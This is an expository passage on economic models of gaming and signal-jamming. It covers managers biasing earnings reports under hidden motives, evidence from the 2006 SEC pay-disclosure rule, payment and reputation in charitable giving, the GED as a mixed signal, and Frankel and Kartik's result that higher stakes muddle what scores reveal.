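The commissioners must vote again before any final rule can take effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* still described the plan as a proposal on November 24, 2026, and reported a group of Wharton professors' view that the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms.

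## Earnings reports by managers whose motives investors cannot see

In Stein's model, investors can undo the inflation in a firm's earnings because they know how much its manager cares about the share price. The accounting scholars Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in *Reporting Bias* (2000). In their model, investors know that managers distort earnings reports, but not how strongly a particular manager wants to do so, or even in which direction.

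Managers can misreport earnings in either direction because some want a low share price. A manager about to sell shares has a reason to overstate earnings, while one about to receive stock options has a reason to understate them, since she can usually buy the shares later at the price on the day of the grant. Managers also differ in how long they plan to stay, how much they fear lawsuits and how much lying bothers them.

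### How much bias a manager adds

A firm is worth v, which counts only the difference from what investors already expected and so averages zero. The manager privately sees the firm's earnings,

e = v + n

where n is accounting noise. She then publishes a report,

x = e + b

where b is the bias. Stein's manager gave up real investments, but this one only alters the accounts. The bias costs her cb²/2, which covers the time it takes, arguments with auditors and the risk of legal trouble. Investors set the share price P equal to their best estimate of v, and she maximises

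mP − cb²/2

Her *motive*, m, is what a one-unit rise in the price is worth to her. Investors know only that m is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σₘ², and is unrelated to v and n, which have variances σᵥ² and σₙ².

The report is the score here, the firm's value is the quality, e is the natural action and m/c is gaming ability, γ.

As before, the manager stops where the last unit of bias costs as much as it brings in. Here that means cb = βm, so

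b = (β/c) × m

True earnings do not appear in this formula, so a manager with a given motive adds the same bias in a good year as in a bad one.

To investors, differences in bias are extra noise with a variance of (β/c)²σₘ². The slope of their best estimate is the variance of the firm's value divided by the variance of the report:

β = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₙ² + (β/c)²σₘ²)

Since β appears on both sides, it has to solve a cubic equation:

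β³σₘ² + β(σᵥ² + σₙ²)c² − σᵥ²c² = 0

Nguyen (2015), in lecture slides on *Reporting Bias*, explains why there is only one solution. The left side is negative when β is zero and rises steadily as β grows, so it crosses zero exactly once. Nguyen also shows that investors still cannot explain a share 1 − β of the variance in value, so informativeness equals β.

Suppose σᵥ² is 1 and there is no accounting noise, so that σₙ² is 0. The table also assumes an average motive of 1.

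| Variance of motives (σₘ²) | Cost of bias (c) | Slope and informativeness (β) | Average bias | Variance of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When investors know the motive, β is 1 and they learn everything, however easy it is to distort the accounts. When motives vary and c is 1, the cubic becomes β³ + β = 1, the same equation as in Frankel and Kartik's example, so β is again 0.68. Halving c doubles every manager's gaming ability and lowers β to 0.5.

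### Why only the spread matters

The average motive, μ, does not appear in the cubic. It appears only in the constant that investors subtract before they apply the slope:

P = β(x − βμ/c)

If μ in the last row of the table rises from 1 to 100, the average bias also rises from 1 to 100. Investors subtract 100 instead of 1 and still learn half of the variance in value. If every manager then had a motive of exactly 100, the average bias would double to 200, but investors would learn everything. Only differences in motive reduce what investors learn, just as only unequal preparation reduced what could be learned about the five test-takers.

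Investors who know managers' motives are guaranteed to learn true earnings only if the price is a linear function of reported earnings, as Fischer and Verrecchia assumed. Ilan Guttman, Ohad Kadan and Eugene Kandel (2006) found other equilibria in which some managers with different earnings issue the same report, so investors cannot recover true earnings from it even when they know the managers' motives.

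### How distrust limits the damage

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, managers distort reports less when investors put less weight on them. Suppose that c is 0.5 and managers expect investors to take reports at face value, with a slope of 1. Each manager would add a bias of twice her motive, the variance of bias would be 4, and reports would explain only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, of the variance in value. At the equilibrium slope of 0.5, managers add half as much bias, so its variance falls to 1 and reports explain 0.5 of the variance in value.

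Repeated regressions soon brought the slope close to equilibrium in Frankel and Kartik's example, but they converge very slowly here. A slope that started at 1 would go to 0.20, then 0.86, 0.25 and 0.80. If c were any lower, the slope would never settle, because each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

Because of the same feedback, managers distort their reports more when investors know their motives. As σₘ² falls, investors trust reports more, so the average bias βμ/c grows. In the table, when c is 0.5, moving from hidden to known motives doubles both informativeness and the average bias, which rises from 1 to 2. A regulator who judged a disclosure rule only by how much managers inflated their earnings would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

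### When managers gain from being able to bias

Stein's manager would be better off if she could not borrow from next year's earnings. Some of Fischer and Verrecchia's managers gain from their freedom to distort. Compared with a world in which nobody can bias reports, and averaged over good and bad earnings, a manager's payoff changes by

β²m(m − 2μ) / (2c)

When the average motive μ is positive, a manager gains if her motive is more than twice the average or if she wants a low price. Suppose μ is 1 and c is 0.5. A manager with a motive of 3 gains 0.75, because she adds 3 units of bias and investors subtract only 1. A manager with a motive of −1 also gains 0.75, because she understates earnings by 1 and investors lower their estimate further to correct for inflation she never added. A manager with the average motive of 1 loses 0.25, because investors subtract exactly what she adds and she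 still bears the cost of the bias.

Averaged over all managers, the change is β²(σₘ² − μ²)/(2c), so managers as a group gain only when the variance of their motives exceeds the square of the average motive. If almost all of them want a high price, investors discount every report heavily, and most managers would welcome a rule that made bias impossible.

### A rule that exposed pay contracts

To test the model, researchers need something that changes what investors know about managers' motives without changing much else. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Ferri, Zheng and Zou, 2017) uses a 2006 rule from the American SEC. The rule required companies to explain executive pay in detail, including the performance targets behind bonuses, the payout for reaching them and when each batch of shares would vest. This let investors see much better,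 before an earnings announcement, what executives stood to gain from the announcement.

The study measures β with the *earnings response coefficient*, the change in share price per dollar of surprise in earnings per share. Ferri and colleagues defined the surprise as the difference between reported earnings and analysts' median forecast, and measured the price change over the three days around the announcement, net of the market's movement. The coefficient is usually well above 1 because a surprise this quarter also changes investors' expectations for later quarters.

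The rule applied to fiscal years that ended on or after December 15, 2006. Firms with a December year-end had to comply at once, while those whose year ended in September, October or November had almost another year. Ferri and colleagues compared how the coefficient changed in the two groups between fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2007. They had 14,509 quarterly announcements from 2,765 firms, of which only 12% came from the later group, so they reweighted that group to match the December firms in size, industry, debt and other characteristics.

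The coefficient rose by 0.925 at the December firms relative to the others, about 20% of its earlier level of 4.57. Without the reweighting, the estimate was 0.648 and only borderline statistically significant.

Most of this difference, however, comes from a fall in the comparison group. The coefficient at December firms rose only from 4.57 to 4.67, while at the other firms it dropped from 5.74 to 4.92. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the coefficient at December firms would have dropped similarly without the rule. Ferri and colleagues found no sign that the two groups had followed different trends since 2004, and a placebo test that dated the rule a year earlier showed no effect. That makes the assumption reasonable, but the comparison group is small, and one bad year in it could produce much of the estimate.

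Comparisons among the December firms don't depend on that group. The SEC wrote to 350 companies to criticise their new pay disclosures, and the coefficient rose more at firms that received no such letter, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. It also rose more at firms disclosing their chief financial officer's pay for the first time, but there were few such firms. These officers' motives matter a great deal because they prepare the accounts.

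The increase appeared only at profitable firms. Investors learn less from a loss because losses usually don't last. Ferri and colleagues also suggest that loss-making firms tend to set pay by judgement instead of by formula, so a detailed description of the contract would reveal less about what the manager wants from this quarter's earnings.

A 20% effect is surprisingly large for a change in pay disclosure. Wilson (2008) found a fall of about 18% after companies had to restate their accounts, which damages their credibility much more directly. But in Fischer and Verrecchia's formula, the coefficient β also rises if investors become less certain of a firm's value beforehand, if earnings measure value better or if bias becomes more costly. Ferri and colleagues found no increase in the size of earnings surprises, which counts against the first explanation. They also saw no reason why a rule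 about pay would make the underlying earnings more accurate.

The cost of bias is harder to dismiss. The model predicts that bias should have increased along with the coefficient, but Ferri and colleagues found no change in four measures of *discretionary accruals*, the part of a firm's non-cash earnings that a statistical model of normal business cannot explain. The measures may be too crude to detect an increase. Ferri and colleagues favour another explanation, that scrutiny increased along with disclosure. Once investors and regulators could see which executives would profit from a good quarter, it became riskier to fake one, and a higher c offset the temptation of a higher β. If so, the rule still made reports more informative, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from knowing managers' motives and how much from restraining the managers.

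### How much noise hidden motives add

The disclosure study shows the direction of an effect but not how much information investors still lose. Several researchers have tried to measure that loss with structural models, as Terry did for the cost of short-termism.

Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2019), in *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality*, used later earnings reports to separate true earnings from distortion at American firms from 1990 to 2016. In their model, the cost of misreporting depends on how far a firm's books are from the truth, so a distortion in one year tends to reverse in the next, while changes in true earnings persist. When reported earnings jump and then fall straight back, they therefore attribute more of the jump to distortion.

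One estimate puts the variance of reporting noise at 45% of the variance of shocks to true earnings. When a firm reports an extra dollar, investors should raise their estimate of its true earnings by only about 60 cents. If the only uncertainty were about this year's noise, the figure would be 1/1.45, or about 69 cents. It is lower because investors are also unsure how far last year's books were from the truth.

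Beyer and colleagues' estimates imply that noise in reported earnings matters much less for valuing the whole firm than for judging this year's performance. They estimated that about 60% of a shock to true earnings carries over from each year to the next. A one-dollar shock therefore adds $2.50 to earnings over time, while a dollar of noise adds nothing. After allowing for this persistence, they found that the variance of noise was only about 5% of the variance of earnings shocks.

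The 45% is too high as a measure of hidden motives alone because it also includes distortions that accounting rules force on honest managers and differences in how strict a firm's auditors and board are that year. The noise also works differently from Fischer and Verrecchia's. In the model that Beyer and colleagues estimated, private circumstances change which report is easiest for the manager to issue, not how much she wants a high price. The amount of noise therefore doesn't depend on how much investors trust the report.

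Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues stayed closer to the original model in *How uncertain is the market about managers’ reporting objectives?* They added data on restatements, in which firms correct their published accounts, assuming that larger distortions are more likely to be discovered. Their sample covers 27,806 yearly reports from 2003 onwards, about 11% of which were later restated for reasons that affected income.

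They found that the price response is steepest when earnings are close to analysts' forecasts and up to ten times flatter for very large surprises. A manager near the forecast therefore gains much more from a small distortion than one who missed it by a wide margin.

The estimates depend heavily on what the researchers assume about true earnings. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the straight-line version to the firms with the highest or lowest earnings surprises, they found practically no uncertainty about motives. When they allowed for the curved price response but still assumed that true earnings surprises follow a normal distribution, they estimated the standard deviation of motives at 1.94% of a firm's assets. This means that a manager one standard deviation from neutral would distort earnings by 1.94% of assets at a point where a surprise worth 1% of assets moves the share price by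 1%. When they instead estimated the distribution of true earnings surprises from the data, the figure fell to 0.52%.

The difference arises because reported surprises cluster tightly around zero but also include many extreme values. If true surprises are assumed to be normally distributed, the estimation can attribute that pattern only to manipulation. Under that assumption, investors who have read the report are still left with 86% of their original uncertainty about true earnings, measured as a standard deviation, compared with a little under half in the other version. Informativeness is about 0.26 in the normal version and roughly 0.8 in the other, although both versions use the same firms and the same theory of how managers behave. The second estimate is more credible because it does not treat every oddity in the data as a sign of gaming.

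Bertomeu and colleagues describe the uncertainty about motives as generally small, and take this as support for Ray Ball's argument that accounting researchers exaggerate how common manipulation is. They estimate an average bias of about a quarter of 1% of assets in the normal version and close to zero in the other. But even when the average is close to zero, much information can be lost if some managers inflate earnings while others understate them, and in both versions the estimated spread of motives is far larger than the average. A spread that large relative to the average also means that managers should gain from the ability to bias their reports, as Bertomeu and colleagues found.

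### How much investors already know about motives

Investors know something about what managers want. *What does the market know?* (Luneva, 2022) uses reported earnings, share prices and analysts' forecasts for 7,410 American firms from 1992 to 2020 to estimate how much investors know before a report comes out. Analysts try to predict the number a firm will report, including any bias, so their forecasts contain clues about how much bias the market expects.

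By this estimate, investors know in advance 76.5% of a report's information about the firm's earnings, but only 36.8% of its information about the manager's motives. In the example where c is 0.5, removing 36.8% of the variance in motives would raise informativeness from 0.50 to 0.56. It would rise to 0.61 if managers kept adding the same bias, but they distort more when investors trust reports more, which removes about half of the improvement.

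Luneva found the same pattern in her full model. If investors had 1% more information about managers' motives, reported earnings would move further from true earnings, lowering her measure of earnings quality by 0.16%, while share prices would become 0.07% more accurate. The opposite signs are built into the model, so the data determine only the sizes of the effects, which are small. Having 1% more information about the firm itself would improve price accuracy much more, by 1.25%.

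Luneva also estimated that the 2006 pay rule increased what investors knew about managers' motives by 13%. This agrees in direction with Ferri and colleagues and suggests that the rule left most of what managers want hidden. Her overall estimate of distortion is high, with a typical gap between reported and true earnings of 74.1% of the standard deviation of true earnings. The figure from Beyer and colleagues is similar, since their variance of 45% corresponds to a standard deviation of 67%. However, both studies assume normal distributions, and that assumption more than tripled the estimated spread of motives in the work of Bertomeu and colleagues.

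### Reports that future employers also read

Investors can learn little about a manager's career plans from her pay contract. In a survey of 169 chief financial officers that Ilia Dichev and colleagues published in 2013, about 80% believed that senior managers misrepresent earnings to avoid harm to their careers. The manager in Holmström's model is also concerned about her career, but she responds by working harder, and employers know how much her career matters to her.

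Feller and Schäfer (2019), in *Deceiving Two Masters*, modelled a manager who wants to impress investors and future employers with the same report. The firm's value v is the sum of the manager's talent, θ, and everything else that makes the firm valuable. Investors want to know v, while employers care only about θ. The manager has a financial motive, m, and a separate career motive, q, and neither audience can see either of them. If the cost of bias is b²/2, she adds

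b = βm + βₜq

where β is the slope for investors and βₜ the slope for employers. Each slope depends on the total variance of the report:

β = Var(v) / Var(x) and βₜ = Var(θ) / Var(x)

Var(x) = Var(v) + β²Var(m) + βₜ²Var(q)

When employers pay more attention to the report, managers distort it more to help their careers. Investors cannot tell how much more, so they learn less about the firm. Likewise, employers learn less from the report when investors pay more attention to it.

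Suppose the variance of the firm's value is 1, of which talent accounts for 0.2, and the variance of the financial motive is 1. If employers ignored the report, its informativeness for investors would be 0.68, as before. If employers also read it and the variance of career motives is 100, informativeness falls to 0.47, so investors learn almost a third less.

Removing information that investors want from a report can therefore help them. If the firm in this example reported only the part of its value unrelated to the manager's talent, employers would have no use for the report, and she would no longer distort it to impress them. The report would explain none of the fifth of the variance in the firm's value that comes from talent, but it would explain more of the rest, raising the total from 47% to 52%.

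This result holds only if career motives vary widely and talent matters enough for employers to care about it, but not so much that the report can't leave it out. If the variance of career motives in the example were 16, investors would learn 0.62 with talent in the report and still 0.52 without it. Feller and Schäfer direct the argument at the International Accounting Standards Board, whose framework asks firms to report how well their management has used the firm's resources and treats investors and creditors as the main readers.

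The proposal would be hard to carry out because it assumes that a manager knows how much of her firm's value comes from her own talent, and that auditors could penalise her for including any of that value in the accounts. Ordinary earnings mix it with the rest of the firm's value, and nobody has measured how widely career motives vary. The argument about a second audience is more robust than the proposal because it does not depend on that audience being employers. Feller and Schäfer show that any further group of readers makes a report less useful to investors if investors are unsure how much the manager wants to impress that group.

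## Paid donors and equivalency diplomas: one act that reflects two traits

Investors cannot separate a firm's earnings from its manager's motives because one report depends on both. Donations and school certificates raise the same problem. Someone may give blood because she is generous or because the clinic pays her, and a student may earn a certificate through intelligence or persistence. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of giving, from *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), people give out of generosity, for a reward and for their reputation, but onlookers see only the gift.

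### Lines of equal giving

Suppose a person's gift, x, depends on her generosity, G, and on how much she values money, M. She receives a payment of p for each unit she gives. Giving x units costs her x²/2 in time and trouble, so the last unit costs x. If we leave reputation aside for now, she gives

x = G + pM

Here G is both the quality that onlookers want to know and the natural action, while the extra giving, pM, is gaming.

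| Donor | Generosity (G) | Value of money (M) | Gift without payment | Gift when p = 1 | Gift when p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gus | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Hal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

On a graph with generosity on the horizontal axis and the value of money on the vertical axis, people who give the same amount lie on a straight line. Without payment the lines are vertical, so an onlooker can infer a donor's generosity exactly from her gift, but nothing about how much she values money. When p is 1, the lines slope down at 45 degrees, and Fay, Gus and Hal all lie on the same one. An onlooker who sees a gift of 6 knows that G and M add up to 6 but cannot tell which of the three gave it. When p is 2, the lines are flatter, and the least generous of the three gives the most.

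Without payment, the next unit is always easier for a more generous person, just as education is easier for the better workers in Spence's model. A payment of 2 makes the next unit easier for Hal than for Fay, so single crossing fails.

Fay, Gus and Hal are an extreme case because the more generous of them care less about money. If the two traits are unrelated, a larger gift is still good news about generosity, but weaker news than before. In general the slope is

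β = (Var(G) + p·Cov(G, M)) / Var(x)

which is negative when generous people care sufficiently less about money and the payment is large enough. A larger gift is then a sign of a less generous giver.

### What payment does to a donor's reputation

Now add reputation. If a donor's stakes in looking generous are s, another unit of giving is worth an extra sβ to her, so her gift becomes

x = G + pM + sβ

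If everyone has the same s, the last term is pure signal-jamming. When generosity and love of money are unrelated, the slope and informativeness are both

β = Var(G) / (Var(G) + p²Var(M))

A higher payment therefore makes giving more profitable and less impressive. The table assumes that both variances are 1, average generosity is 4, the average value of money is 1 and the stakes are 4.

| Payment (p) | Slope and informativeness (β) | Given out of generosity | Given for money | Given for reputation | Average gift |
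|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

In the example, any payment between about 0.27 and 3.73 makes average giving lower than it would be with no payment. Donors give less because a gift now earns them less credit, not because they dislike being paid or have become less generous. Psychologists call this the *overjustification effect*, in which a visible reward leads people to doubt that someone acted for the act's own sake.

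Very small payments still raise giving slightly in this example, but they can reduce it if donors also mind looking greedy. Without payment, a gift reveals nothing about M, but once there is any payment, a larger gift suggests a greater love of money. If donors lose more than 1 when onlookers' estimate of M rises by one unit, even the smallest payment reduces giving. If M varied ten times as much as G, a loss of 0.1 would be enough. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why effort drops sharply in some experiments as soon as payment begins. They argue that outside the laboratory, the drop should come where the payment starts to exceed the value of the donor's time, which can be well above zero.

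The formula also suggests which thank-you gifts a charity should choose. Donors differ little in how much they want a mug or an umbrella, because it is cheap and they can buy a similar one in a shop. Bénabou and Tirole think this is why charities give such gifts in mass campaigns. A gift that a few donors badly wanted would cast more doubt on every donor's motives.

### Donors who care differently about reputation

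Donors may also differ in their stakes s, and onlookers cannot see who gives mainly to look good. If there is no payment and the stakes have a variance of 1, the slope must satisfy β = 1/(1 + β²), so β is about 0.68, the same as for managers with hidden motives.

Suppose a hospital starts to publicise its donors' names, which raises everyone's stakes eightfold. Onlookers become more suspicious of every gift, and β falls to 0.23. If the stakes averaged 4 before, reputational giving rises from 2.7 to 7.3 units per donor, which is less than a threefold increase. Bénabou and Tirole show that such giving eventually grows only with the cube root of publicity, although more publicity never reduces it in this case. They also note that anonymous gifts are typically under 1% of donations and that people generally admire them most.

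### Experiments with payment and publicity

In a 2009 experiment, Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested whether payment spoils a donor's image. They asked 161 Princeton students to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes, and gave money to a charity for each pair of presses. The rate began at one cent and fell in steps to a hundredth of a cent. Some students could also earn the same amount for themselves. Some worked in private, while others had to tell the room afterwards which charity they had worked for and how much they had earned for it and for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned students to these conditions and to a charity, either the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association (NRA).

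Students who worked for the Red Cross pressed this many pairs on average:

| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| No payment to the student | 517 | 900 |
| Payment to the student | 737 | 814 |

Publicity added 383 pairs when students earned nothing but only 77 when they were paid. Payment raised effort in private but had no significant effect in public, as the theory predicts if payment mainly damages a donor's image.

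The students who worked in public were physically able to press more pairs. A separate group of 26 students, who could win up to $20 for themselves, averaged 1,290 pairs. All of them pressed at least 900, while half of the students who worked for the Red Cross in public pressed fewer. Students were not showing off how fast they could type either, since publicity did not raise effort for the NRA, which most Princeton students viewed unfavourably.

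However, the experiment had eight conditions, with only about 20 students in each. It also measured how hard people worked, not what onlookers thought of them, so it supports the proposed inference only indirectly. A follow-up with 151 people on exercise bikes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar pattern, but the researchers introduced payment only in the later weeks, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

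The most relevant field evidence comes from a study in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Bénabou and Tirole report the shares who agreed.

| | No payment | About $7 | About $7, which the donor could pass on to a cancer charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The rise among men was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole can explain the whole pattern if women care more than men about appearing generous, to others or to themselves. Women would then donate more than men without payment, be more discouraged when payment raised doubts about their motives, and donate more again when they could give the money away. But this explanation came after the fact, and the experiment did not measure how much participants cared about their image. If the six groups were of equal size, each had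 about 40 people, and the fall among women was about nine donors.

Payment can also change who gives without reducing the total. William Upton found in 1973 that a reward brought in new blood donors while regular donors gave less. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim later found that rewards raised turnout at American Red Cross blood drives, although many of the extra donors came from neighbouring drives that offered no reward. The evidence that payment weakens the reputational motive is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces the blood supply.

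### A certificate for clever dropouts

Onlookers often want to know about both traits. An American who leaves high school without graduating can earn a General Educational Development (GED) certificate, which officially counts as equivalent to a high-school diploma, by passing an eight-hour test. Almost 500,000 people passed in 2008 (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010, *The GED*).

The American Council on Education created the equivalency test in 1942 for soldiers who had enlisted before finishing school. Its designers assumed that military service had already taught these soldiers discipline and maturity, so the test only had to measure knowledge. By 1957 most test-takers were civilians, and employers had no such assurance of their persistence. The median test-taker in 1989 had prepared for 30 hours, while an ordinary student spends about 1,080 hours in class each year.

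*The Importance of Noncognitive Skills* (Rubinstein and Heckman, 2001) describes the certificate as a mixed signal because its holders do well on tests but are less likely to persist with what they start. They are more likely than other dropouts to enter college, but few finish more than one semester. They also leave jobs early and do badly in the military. Heckman called them "wise guys" in the University of Chicago Chronicle, a harsh label to apply to every holder based on group averages.

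In a plain comparison, holders have higher hourly wages and annual earnings than other dropouts. *Decoding the GED Signal* reports that Rubinstein and Heckman found a zero or negative difference for men once they compared people of equal cognitive ability. Later estimates by Heckman and Paul LaFontaine also adjust for differences in who has a job:

| Hourly wage compared with dropouts of equal test ability | GED holders | High-school graduates who did not go to college |
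|---|---|---|
| Men | 1% lower | 3.6% higher |
| Women | 1.7% higher | 10.6% higher |

If employers knew nothing about an applicant except the certificate, they would pay holders the same premium whatever their ability, and the premium would remain after adjusting for ability. Since it nearly vanishes, employers must see ability in other ways, and the certificate itself adds little to a man's wage. The small advantage for women also makes sense if the certificate is evidence about both ability and persistence. Women more often leave school because of pregnancy or marriage, so dropping out is weaker evidence that they lack persistence.

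Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, reached a different result. Because pass marks differed by state, they could compare people with the same score who did and did not hold a certificate. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19% but had no significant effect for minority dropouts.

The two findings may be compatible, because Tyler and colleagues studied people close to the pass mark, while the other estimates cover certificate holders in general. But Yona Rubinstein objected that weaker candidates study hardest where the pass mark is high. If that studying adds nothing to their value at work, their scores overstate their ability, and the comparison makes the certificate look too valuable. Unequal gaming would then distort the study's own measure of ability. Heckman and colleagues, who relay the objection,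 are a party to the dispute. The objection also comes from a model, so it does not show how large the error is.

### When passing a test is bad news

*A Model of Mixed Signals With Applications to Countersignalling* (2007), by Araujo, Gottlieb and Moreira, models a job market in which each signal carries two pieces of information. The model predicts that the GED will signal high cognitive skill and low persistence, and will not affect wages.

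Suppose students' cognitive skill and persistence are unrelated, and each is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Students graduate if the two add up to at least 10. Dropouts can pass the equivalency test if their cognitive skill is at least 6, and everyone who can pass takes it. A dropout with a cognitive skill of 7 must have a persistence below 3, or she would have graduated. A dropout with a cognitive skill of 2 can have a persistence of almost 8. Among dropouts, passing the test is therefore a sign of higher cognitive skill but lower persistence.

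The last three columns of the table show an average worker's value in jobs that weight persistence one, two and three times as heavily as cognitive skill.

| Group | Cognitive skill | Persistence | Equal weight | Double weight | Triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropouts who pass | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Other dropouts | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 | 13.7 |
| Graduates | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 |

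Employers who give persistence double weight should pay dropouts with and without the certificate the same, even though the certificate reveals a good deal about each trait. If they give persistence even more weight, they should prefer dropouts without the certificate.

Nobody would acquire a signal if its only effect were to lower their wage. The GED also gives access to most colleges and takes little time, so people can have good reasons to take the test even if some employers hold it against them.

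*Countersignalling* occurs when some of the most able people choose less of a signal than people with less ability. Araujo, Gottlieb and Moreira find this more likely in jobs that require a different mix of skills than schooling does. If school mainly rewards cognitive skill and a job mainly needs persistence, the best candidates for the job may not be the ones who found school easiest.

Countersignalling can arise even when people differ in only one trait. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, derive it in a model where observers also have noisy information about quality, such as a reference. Workers of medium quality signal because an unlucky reference could make them look bad. The best workers can trust their references to set them apart from the worst, so they can forgo signalling, which distinguishes them from the medium workers. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022) point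 out that much of the early work on such cases assumed a few types of people or special payoffs, and they analyse a continuous range of types.

### A supervisor with favourites

The two traits can also belong to different people. In a 1996 paper, Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel studied a firm that relies on a supervisor's report to learn how well a worker suits her job. The supervisor likes some workers more than others, and the firm cannot tell how much of a good report reflects merit and how much reflects favouritism. Frankel and Kartik credit the paper with the framework they use for natural actions and gaming ability.

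In a simplified version, each one-unit improvement in the report raises the worker's pay by b dollars. The supervisor values each extra dollar of her pay at L, which is negative if he dislikes her. The effort and risk of shading the report by d units lower his payoff by d²/2, so he shades it by bL. If merit and L are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, informativeness is 1/(1 + b²), which is 0.80 when b is 0.5 and 0.50 when b is 1.

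The firm therefore has to choose between motivating workers and learning about them. Larger bonuses make workers try harder, but they also give supervisors more reason to help their friends, so the firm gets worse information about who suits which job.

Adding a second supervisor helps in two ways. If pay depends on the average of two supervisors' reports, and their likes and dislikes are unrelated, some of the favouritism cancels out. Each supervisor also controls only half as much of the worker's pay, so he shades his report half as much. When b = 1, informativeness rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

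## Frankel and Kartik's result on higher stakes

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik found that when people have more to gain from a high score, or when the score becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn less from it about natural actions and more about gaming ability. Prendergast and Topel's model showed the same pattern in a much narrower setting, where a firm learned less about its workers when it paid larger bonuses.

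In their model, a person knows her own natural action η and gaming ability γ. She picks the score x that maximises what the observer's estimate is worth to her, less the cost of moving away from η. In Frankel and Kartik's leading example, she maximises

sη̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ

where η̂(x) is the observer's estimate of η after seeing x. If the estimate rises by β for each extra unit of score, that unit is worth sβ to her. It costs her 2(x − η)/γ, so she stops at

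x = η + sβγ/2

Gaming costs twice as much here as in the formula g = sβγ, so stakes of 2 have the same effect here as stakes of 1 did there. Easier manipulation works like higher stakes because, in the formula, doubling everyone's γ changes x in the same way as doubling s.

### Dora and Eve as the stakes rise

Of the five test-takers, Dora would score 550 without gaming and has a gaming ability of 2, while Eve would score 600 and has a gaming ability of 1. An admissions officer knows that there is one student of each type, but not which is which. Each student gains 50s if the officer thinks she is Eve rather than Dora.

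If s is below 25, both can get their natural scores, and the officer can tell them apart. Reaching 600 would cost Dora 50²/2, or 1,250, which is more than she would gain by passing for Eve.

When stakes are between 25 and about 291, Eve has to game to get a score that isn't worth matching for Dora. When s is 100, being taken for Eve is worth 5,000, which is exactly what it would cost Dora to score 650. Scoring 650 costs Eve only 2,500, so she does it, and the officer can still tell them apart. Eve is in the same position as the better workers in Spence's model, who paid for education only to distinguish themselves.

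When s is above 291, this no longer works. At an s of 400, being taken for Eve is worth 20,000. Dora could reach a score of 750 for that money, but Eve could reach only 741. A score costs Dora more in total than it costs Eve if it is below 721, and less if it is above. So once the prize is large enough that the students compete at scores above 721, Dora can afford a higher score than Eve, even though she is the weaker student.

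As the stakes keep rising, the officer's estimates for different scores must move closer together. If one score earned a much better estimate than another, both students would do what it took to get the higher score, and requiring an even higher score would only help Dora. In the limit, the officer learns nothing about which of them is the better student.

### What the general result requires

Frankel and Kartik's general result depends on this reversal, not on squared costs. They assume that each further point above the natural action costs more than the last, that a higher η or γ lowers the cost of each point, and that the advantage passes from people with a high η to people with a high γ once scores are high enough. Under these conditions, an observer can learn natural actions fully when the stakes are very low but learns almost nothing about them when the stakes are very high.

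Intermediate stakes are harder to compare because the same stakes can support several equilibria. When each trait has only two possible values, Frankel and Kartik show that for any equilibrium at higher stakes, there is one at lower stakes that reveals at least as much about natural actions. This does not guarantee that every group will settle on the more informative equilibrium.

Frankel and Kartik get exact numbers from a special case with squared costs, a payoff proportional to the observer's estimate, and an *elliptical* distribution of the two traits, meaning that points of equal likelihood form ellipses on a graph of η against γ. For every distribution in this family, including the normal, the observer's best estimate of η is a straight-line function of the score, so a linear regression gives the best estimate. If the traits are unrelated or positively correlated, there is exactly one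 linear equilibrium with a positive slope.

Suppose both traits have a variance of 1 and are independent. The slope then has to satisfy

β = 1 / (1 + s²β²/4)

which is a cubic equation like Fischer and Verrecchia's.

| Stakes (s) | Slope, and informativeness about natural actions | Informativeness about gaming ability | Points added per unit of gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
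| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3 |

The score depends only on η and γ, so its informativeness about the two traits adds up to 1 in each row. When it becomes less informative about η, it becomes more informative about γ by the same amount.

When the stakes are close to zero, people game so little that almost all of the variation in scores still comes from their natural differences. At stakes of 60, one more unit of gaming ability raises the score three times as much as one more unit of natural action. As the stakes get large, gaming grows only with their cube root, as reputational giving does with publicity.

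High stakes help an observer who wants to know γ. For example, a company recruiting search-engine optimisation specialists would learn more from a website's ranking if a lot of money depended on it.

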